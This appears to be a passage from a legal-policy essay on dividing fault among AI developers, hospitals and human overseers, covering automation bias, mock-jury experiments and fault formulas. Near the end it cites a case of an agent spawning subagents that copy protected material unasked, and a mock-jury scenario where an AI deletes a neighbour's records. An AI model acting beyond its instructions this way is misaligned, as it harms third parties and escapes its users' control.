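Automation bias varies a great deal with the task. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found none in school-board decisions about employing teachers. One reason may be that people doubt whether an algorithm can judge a teacher, while doctors and pilots are used to machines that work. All of these experiments also used simpler advice than current AI systems produce. Well-argued advice from a system that is rarely wrong could be harder to resist, so the 27% and 55% figures are a poor guide to how well today's overseers would do.

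### The moral crumple zone

If overseers can't reliably catch errors, a law that blames them for missing one will do little to prevent more errors. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this worry. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

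Htin's main example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

The case only partly supports the claim, because the driver faced the criminal charge and much of the public anger, but the company settled the family's civil claim. The driver had also been plainly careless, as had the motorist in Key Largo who was looking for his phone. Elish's idea fits better where the overseer was trying to do the job. Htin mentions social workers who use algorithms to judge the risk to a child. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the algorithm and a tragedy follows, but also blame them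 if they follow it and it turns out to discriminate.

Employed overseers have more protection in a civil claim than the metaphor suggests, because their employer normally pays the damages when they are careless. They still face the investigation, damage to their reputation and perhaps the loss of their job. These consequences can be severe, and no rule for dividing damages between a hospital and a developer will remove them.

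Htin also argues that a regulator who demands oversight that no human can perform is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". This overstates the problem, because negligence law requires only reasonable care. In Htin's own example, a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns that no human eye can see. Verifying its output would take unlimited effort, so a court could find that the doctor was not negligent.

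The main danger for an overseer is that jurors will judge with hindsight. A missed tumour can look obvious once everyone knows where it is, and jurors may underestimate how hard it was to see in 30 seconds. If they judge fairly, an overseer who did a reasonable job should not be held liable, and the question becomes whether someone gave the overseer an unreasonable job.

### What employers can change

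Even if the threat of a lawsuit doesn't help a tired doctor concentrate, liability can still improve oversight by influencing what the hospital does. The hospital can set the time allowed per scan, change the order in which information appears on the screen, train doctors to handle the tool's failures, and make clear that they may overrule it.

The birth study offers some indirect support. Currie and MacLeod point out that hospitals also had a reason to change their practices after the reforms, since a hospital that was less than half responsible could no longer owe the whole loss. Some of the 13% fall in preventable complications may have come from better procedures rather than more attentive doctors, but the two effects can't be told apart from birth certificates.

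American employers can be liable for damage their staff cause even when the employer was not at fault. Under the German rules that Mayrhofer analyses, an employer is liable only if it was itself at fault, although the law presumes that it was. It must select, instruct and supervise each person carefully. Mayrhofer argues that employers have much the same duties for AI systems, and must also coordinate how staff and AI systems work together.

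The employer's own duty also matters in America, because the employer's automatic liability depends on the doctor's negligence. If a doctor reads each scan as well as anyone could in 30 seconds and misses a tumour, the doctor was arguably not negligent, and in that case the hospital is not automatically liable. The patient can then win against the hospital only by showing that 30 seconds was too little time. The employer's own duty therefore covers the case that worries Elish, in which the overseer never had a fair chance to catch the error.

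German courts require an employer to take safety measures that are "possible" and "reasonable". Mayrhofer uses the experiments to identify which measures are possible. The employer can have staff write down their own view before they see the AI's, give them advice from more than one system, and train them to handle disagreement. It can also tell them how well the AI performs and why their task matters, and make the AI's reasoning understandable. An employer may not trick its staff into better decisions, for example by pretending that an AI's advice came from a colleague when the law requires the employer to disclose the source.

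To decide which measures are reasonable, Mayrhofer starts from a test by the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by its size, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a hospital's tool gives wrong advice on 2% of scans. Suppose also that having doctors record their own reading before they see the advice would raise their accuracy on those scans from 55% to 66%, halfway to their accuracy when working alone. This would prevent 22 errors in every 10,000 scans. If an error causes an average loss of $20,000, the measure saves an average of $44 per scan. The hospital would be negligent to omit it if the extra time costs $30 per scan, but not if it costs $60.

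The saving depends on whether the doctor and the tool make different mistakes, since an independent reading adds little if both miss the same faint tumours. Mayrhofer also expects more from a wealthy market leader than from a small firm, because the leader can more easily afford the same expense. This is realistic about what small clinics can afford, but it gives their patients less protection.

Some measures can backfire. Training and experience help staff understand a tool, but months of correct answers can make them complacent, and seeing a few errors can make them distrust it. To address this, Htin would have hospitals train staff on simulated failures, much as American railway rules require training on the limits of automatic train control. He would also make deployers liable for leaving out "friction", such as a step that has judges enter their own reasoning before they see a risk score.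 But friction takes time, and employers often buy these tools to save time. If a hospital adds such a step but keeps the same daily quota of scans, its doctors may just rush through it.

Htin goes further and would treat any high-stakes use of a system as a breach of duty if the system cannot display its uncertainty or show which data it relied on. That seems too strict. The experiments support an independent first reading more strongly than any particular display, and a hospital could satisfy Htin's rule by adding a coloured overlay that its doctors ignore. A duty to test whether the hospital's own doctors catch planted errors would be harder to satisfy with a token measure.

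The EU's AI Act requires that people "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, but it leaves courts to decide what that involves. The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have given injured people limited help in proving that an employer had failed. One of its recitals suggested excluding cases in which a person had considered an AI's advice and then acted on it, on the theory that the damage is easy to trace to that person. Mayrhofer finds this unconvincing. A patient can usually show that the doctor's decision led to the injury, but it is much harder to show that the hospital had organised the check badly, because the hospital holds the staffing plans, training records and system logs that would prove it.

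## Whether fault percentages can be trusted

Even a patient who obtains the hospital's staffing plans and system logs needs a jury to turn that evidence into percentages of fault. All the main rules for dividing a loss rely on those percentages to some extent, and under a threshold rule a single percentage point can decide the outcome.

### Where jurors put the machine's share

In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment in which 199 American adults acted as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases in which a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used a generative AI system and the company that had built and supplied it. The researchers call this company the deployer, but it corresponds to the developer of the scan tool.

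| Case | What happened | Answers that blamed the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared the recordings. A scammer used one to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan, ignored its warning to see a doctor, and fasted on a friend's advice. | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for strangers. | 39.6% |
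| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from their shared server. | 37.1% |

Participants first learned a simple test of legal fault, which required carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeable harm. They then divided the fault among the victim, the user, the developer and the AI system. In the second phase, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In the third phase, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and answered again, with an on-screen calculator that updated as they typed.

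In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the business records and gave the developer none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave it 20% in the manuscript case but thought the developer should teach the system not to repeat confidential material. Whether participants blamed the AI had little to do with how much they thought of everyday AI systems as having minds.

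Nguyen and colleagues call it "leakage" when the AI's share moves to the victim or the user instead of the developer. They measure leakage in two ways and illustrate both with three participants. In the manuscript case, all three first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the developer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

The absolute measure assumes that the developer should take over all of the AI's 15%, which gives 10% to the victim, 55% to the developer and 35% to the user. One participant gave this split. The second answered 12/47/41, which assigns 7 of the AI's 15 points to the developer, 2 to the victim and 6 to the user.

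The proportional measure instead assumes that people drop the AI and scale up the other shares to total 100. That also gives about 12/47/41, so the second participant's answer shows no leakage on this measure. The third participant answered 25/30/45. This counts as leakage on both measures, because the developer's share fell even though there was more fault to divide, and the victim and the user both got more than scaling would give them.

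Absolute leakage appeared in 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. It went only to the victim in 23 answers, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. Proportional leakage appeared in 26 (27%) of the 95 answers left after excluding two that had put all the fault on the AI.

The 73% figure depends on a view about who should answer for an AI system's errors, and Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to that view. Nearly two thirds of the figure disappears if scaling up is a fair way to redistribute the fault. The 27% is harder to explain away, but it amounts to only about 7% of all answers, because most people never blamed the AI. Every participant received the same instruction, so the study had no comparison group to show how much people would have changed their answers on a second attempt without it.

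### Jurors rank better than they measure

Participants also answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it had caused the harm and whether it could and should have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues used each person's answers to predict how that person would divide the fault.

The answers predicted the order of the parties' fault shares well but the amounts badly. In the second phase, the party with more counts against it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. When a participant gave identical answers about two parties, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance.

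Yes-or-no questions can't show that one person was much more careless than another when both failed to prevent an accident, so part of the spread is probably a real judgment of degree. The participants also worked alone, without witnesses or lawyers, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Twelve jurors deliberating together might settle on more consistent figures. Still, a difference of 10 points is worth $100,000 in the scan case.

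If people are better at ranking fault than at measuring it, it matters where a threshold is set. When the victim is blameless and there are two defendants, a threshold of more than 50% only requires the jury to decide which defendant behaved worse, while a threshold of 60%, as in Pennsylvania, requires it to decide by how much.

### What jurors do near a cliff

A juror who knows where a threshold lies may also adjust the fault percentage to cross it. In the third phase of the experiment, a third of the participants learned only proportional rules. The rest learned one of four rules with a liability cliff: joint and several liability, the same rule with a 51% threshold, contributory negligence, or a bar on victims with at least 50% of the fault.

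Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold after participants learned of it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, whose participants did not know about the thresholds, 3 of 131 answers crossed them. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect by itself, but together they raised the proportion of answers on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

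Participants who moved a fault share across a legal threshold and explained why cited the facts of the case and did not mention the legal rule. One raised the developer's share in the manuscript case from 10% to 51%, the point at which it would owe everything. This participant assumed that the developer had led the user to believe the file would be safe, which the case description did not suggest. Another lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the bar on recovery, and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word. A third cut a victim's share from 20% to zero after reconsidering what the victim could have foreseen, which may have been an honest change of mind. A judge reading these explanations would have trouble telling which jurors had adjusted their findings to reach the outcome they wanted.

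Real juries seem to adjust more. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, compared 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005, some from states with pure comparative fault and the rest from states that bar recovery by a victim who is more than 50% at fault. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows what the findings in states with a bar would look like if some cases above 50% had never reached a jury and nothing else had changed.

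| Victim's share of fault | States without a bar | States with a bar | Expected if only cases above 50% went missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 59.2% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% | 14.3% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 18.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

After adjusting for the type of claim, the parties and the state's population, Best and Donohue found that a bar lowered the probability of a finding above 50% by about 21.5 percentage points. It raised the probability of a finding of exactly 50% by 12.9 points, and of one from 40% to 49% by 12 points.

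Some cases are missing because people who were mostly to blame have little reason to sue where they would get nothing. Best and Donohue argue that this cannot explain the extra findings just below the line, because no lawyer can predict a jury's percentage that precisely. The last column partly supports them. Findings from 40% to 49% are five points more common than missing cases alone would produce, but at exactly 50% the excess is only two points. Wisconsin's figures also leave room for doubt. Judges there do not tell juries about the bar, yet only one of its 28 juries put a victim above 50%. Jurors may have known the rule anyway, or few such cases may have come to trial.

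Several differences between the experiment and real trials help explain why the mock jurors moved less. The mock jurors had already chosen a figure, and the researchers reminded them of it before asking again, while most real juries learn of the bar before they settle on a number. In the two cases used to test the bar, only 40% of answers had started with the victim between 50% and 70%, where a small change could make a difference. Real jurors have also spent days in a room with the injured person. The court data are therefore the better guide to how strongly a bar on recovery influences a jury, even though states were not randomly assigned their rules.

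That pull weakens the protection a developer gets when the careless user is also the victim. If jurors privately consider a driver 55% to blame, the driver may recover half the damages instead of nothing.

Jurors who put less fault on the victim might compensate by awarding lower damages. Best and Donohue describe an earlier mock-jury experiment by Leibman, Bennett and Fetter in which people who knew about the bar put slightly less fault on the victim but also set lower damages, so the total came out about the same. In the real verdicts, Best and Donohue found no significant difference in damages.

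Their data do not cover thresholds for defendants. The 51% threshold for joint liability had the largest estimated effect of the four rules in the experiment, at 6.8 points, but the interval ran from −1.3 to 14.9.

### An exception for generative AI

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception for states that normally limit each defendant's liability to its own share of the loss. When two or more parties carelessly deploy or use a generative AI system and unintentionally cause an indivisible harm, each would be liable for the whole recoverable loss. Nevada and Oregon already have similar exceptions for some environmental harms, such as toxic spills.

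They first argue that blame shifts to users, who usually have less money than the developer, so victims collect less than they should. The table applies this argument to the three participants in the manuscript case, assuming the user has no money.

| Second answer (victim/developer/user) | Victim collects under several liability | Victim collects under the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 10/55/35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
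| 12/47/41 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25/30/45 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The exception helps the victim in every row, but it is a poor fix for leakage. With the 25/30/45 answer, the victim still loses $15,000 to blame that moved from the AI to the victim. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their exception does nothing when blame moves only to the victim, which happened in 23 of the 97 answers. With the 10/55/35 answer, no blame leaked, yet the exception makes the developer pay another $35,000 for the user's own carelessness. The user's insolvency may justify that, but the same argument would apply if no AI were involved.

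A more direct remedy for leakage would be to instruct jurors to count the AI system's conduct as the developer's, much as an employer answers for an employee. If the third participant had followed that instruction, the victim would have collected $55,000 under several liability and kept the original 10% share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the employment analogy but did not test such an instruction. The instruction would have to allow for cases in which the user's careless prompt explains what the system did.

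Their second argument is that jurors rarely cross a cliff and so would be unlikely to invent fault by an innocent developer to reach its money. Among participants who learned the ordinary rule of joint liability, 58 answers had put the developer at zero fault, and only two of these then changed to give it some. This is reassuring, but participants had little reason to add fault. If a juror blames the user, the user already owes the full recoverable amount, so blaming the developer as well does not raise the total on the calculator. It helps the victim only if the user cannot pay, and the researchers left out everyone's finances, as American trials usually do. Participants could have guessed that a restaurant owner had less money than an AI company, but a victim's lawyer in a real trial would have more chances to give jurors that impression.

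### When a human and a machine both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver, either a human or a machine, was in control, and a second was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both erred, they blamed the human more.

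People seem to blame a machine less when a human is also present. On a 100-point scale, a fully automated car received 75.6 points of blame for failing to avoid the pedestrian, compared with 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching it. The Key Largo jury was judging the second kind of case, in which both the human and the machine failed.

The difference varied a great deal, however. The human received about 17 points more than the machine in the first two studies, but only 2.6 points more in the last, which used realistic news stories and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. These were separate ratings for each driver, not shares that add up to 100. Nguyen and colleagues mention work by Franklin and colleagues that found more blame for automated drivers in every situation tested. Awad and colleagues warn that juries could be too lenient on carmakers, and they suggest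 federal safety standards instead. The direction of their result supports the warning, but a 2.6-point difference would rarely change a verdict much.

How people judge a doctor's mistake depends heavily on whether the AI tool was right. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people a case in which a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). With no AI involved, 56% sided with the patient. Half did when an AI tool had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the tool had found it and the radiologist disagreed.

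An alert is a good reason to look again, so some of that increase is fair. But jurors see only the alert that turned out to be right. If nine in ten of a tool's alerts are false alarms, a doctor who overrules one is usually correct, and jurors need that figure to judge the decision. When both the tool and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the tool wrongly cleared a scan cut the proportion siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks such figures correct a belief that AI gets everything right. They may also have made relying on the tool seem more reasonable, which would be a worse reason to excuse a failed check.

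The order in which a radiologist works also affects how people judge fault. In a later experiment with 282 people, the radiologist again overruled a correct alert. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had fallen short of the duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI's result already available. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. The patient was harmed either way, because doctors then gave a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). A hospital that requires a first reading without AI may therefore reduce its liability as well as its doctors' errors.

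Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, looked at treatment instead of diagnosis. In its scenarios, a cancer patient was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the dose of chemotherapy. Americans rated how reasonable the doctor had been on a seven-point scale. When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted the advice scored 5.45 and those who rejected it scored 4.74. When it recommended a non-standard dose, the scores were about the same, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. Doctors therefore got no clear credit for keeping to the standard dose against the AI's advice. Laypeople and physicians in Germany also rated the two choices as roughly equal.

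The three medical experiments concern whether a doctor behaved reasonably or should be liable, not what percentage of the fault the doctor should bear. They still suggest that facts about the tool can considerably change how an overseer fares in court, even when the overseer's mistake is the same.

### Calculating the shares

A formula would at least give every jury the same answer. The best known is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Applied to a loss, the formula adds the parties' errors one at a time, in every possible order, and measures how much each error increases the loss. A party's share is the average increase from its error across all the orders.

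In a version of the scan case where the patient did nothing wrong, the developer skipped one minor test, and the doctor was reading messages on a phone instead of looking at the scan. Either party could have prevented the $1,000,000 loss by doing its job. If the developer's error comes first, it adds nothing, because a careful doctor would have caught it, and the doctor's error then adds the whole $1,000,000. If the doctor's error comes first, the developer's error adds the whole amount. Each error therefore adds an average of $500,000.

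Now suppose the developer knew its tool missed this type of tumour and hid the fact, while the doctor studied the scan for ten minutes and made a small slip. Each party's Shapley value is still $500,000. A jury might put 80% of the fault on the doctor in the first version and 10% in the second. But the formula depends only on whether each error was necessary for the harm, so when both were, it always splits the loss equally, however careless either party was.

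If the patient's missed appointment was also necessary, as in the original example, each of the three would bear a third. The patient would lose $333,333 instead of the $100,000 under the jury's 10%. The shares also depend on how many companies built the tool. If two careless firms had built it and both firms' errors were necessary, there would be four causes, and the hospital's share would fall from a third to a quarter.

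The formula is more useful when it divides risk instead of the harm in a single case. Suppose tests show that the chance of missing a tumour is 2% if everyone is careful, 4% if only the developer is careless, 8% if only the hospital is, and 14% if both are. Carelessness by both adds 12 percentage points of risk. The developer's carelessness adds 2 points if counted first and 6 if counted second, an average of 4. The hospital's adds 6 or 10, an average of 8. The developer's share is therefore one third and the hospital's is two thirds. This is closer to what a jury means by fault, but it still ignores what each precaution would have cost and what each party knew.

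In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure, the degree of responsibility. A party's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the party's conduct became a but-for cause. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter could decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each person on the winning side has a degree of 1.

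| Case | Each party's Shapley share | Each party's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Either the tool or the doctor could have saved the patient, and both failed | 1/2 | 1 |
| The hospital treats only if both flag the tumour, and both missed it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Four people each poison the coffee, and three drops would kill | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they cannot be used directly as shares of the damages. A value of 1 for both the developer and the hospital fits the view, used to argue for joint liability, that each caused the whole harm. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages a party's responsibility over the situations it thought possible beforehand. This takes account of what the party knew, but a court would have to work out what the party believed and how confident it was in each belief.

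Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer designed a measure specifically for people who work with automated systems, which they published in 2020. It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, written H:

human responsibility = H(final decision | tool's output) / H(final decision)

The numerator measures how uncertain the final decision remains once the tool's output is known. The doctor's responsibility is zero if the doctor always agrees with the tool, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if the doctor's decisions are unrelated to the tool's output. Suppose the tool flags half of a set of difficult scans and the doctor overrules it equally often on flagged and unflagged scans. The doctor's responsibility is then about 8% if the doctor overrules the tool on one scan in 100, and 47% if on one in ten.

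This score measures a person's actual influence over many decisions, which can be nearly the opposite of legal fault. A doctor who approves everything without looking scores zero, although a patient would sue over that failure. A careful doctor who examines every scan and happens to agree with an excellent tool also scores zero. A score near zero is still a useful warning that a hospital's human check may be a formality, and an investigator could then find out whether the doctor examined the scans.

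### The records a court would need

Whichever formula it used, a court would still need evidence about the accident. It would have to answer several factual questions to divide fault among the scan tool's developer, the hospital and the doctor.

| Question | Useful records | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| Would a properly made tool have found the tumour? | The original scan, the exact version and settings of the tool, and a corrected version for comparison | Developer and hospital |
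| What did the doctor see? | The output as it appeared on the screen, with any warning or confidence score, and the time it appeared | Hospital |
| Did the doctor form an independent view? | A first reading with a time stamp from before the AI's result, and any later changes | Hospital |
| Was a proper check possible? | Daily scan quotas, staffing, training, and how often doctors overruled the tool | Hospital |
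| What did the developer know? | Test results, error rates for different kinds of patient, complaints, and what it told customers | Developer |

A company that replaces its model every few weeks would have to keep the old versions so that someone could rerun the patient's scan on the one that misread it. The final report alone would not show whether the doctor had changed an earlier opinion to match the AI's.

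Cases involving AI agents require longer records. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy protected material on a large scale, though the user never asked for that. To trace the harm back to people, a court would need records of the user's instruction, the agents' instructions to one another, each agent's permissions, and any steps a person approved.

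Mukherjee and Chang would arrange such evidence in a graph of who and what influenced the result. They would also examine the goals the system pursued, how well it predicted consequences and what safeguards it had, as indirect evidence of human intent, foresight and care. This is a sensible way to find the choices that mattered. For example, if safeguards were missing, attention would turn to whoever decided to release the agent without them. But to set the percentages, jurors would still have to compare a developer's decision about safeguards with a user's vague instruction.

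Records of a single case may never show how closely the doctor was paying attention. The hospital could help by testing its doctors with planted errors, provided that the errors never affected treatment. Suppose its doctors catch 40% of planted errors when they have 30 seconds per scan and 80% when they have two minutes. A jury would then have a specific reason to blame much of the problem on the quota rather than on the doctor who missed the tumour. The doctor could better answer an accusation of carelessness, and the developer could show that the hospital had known its check was weak.
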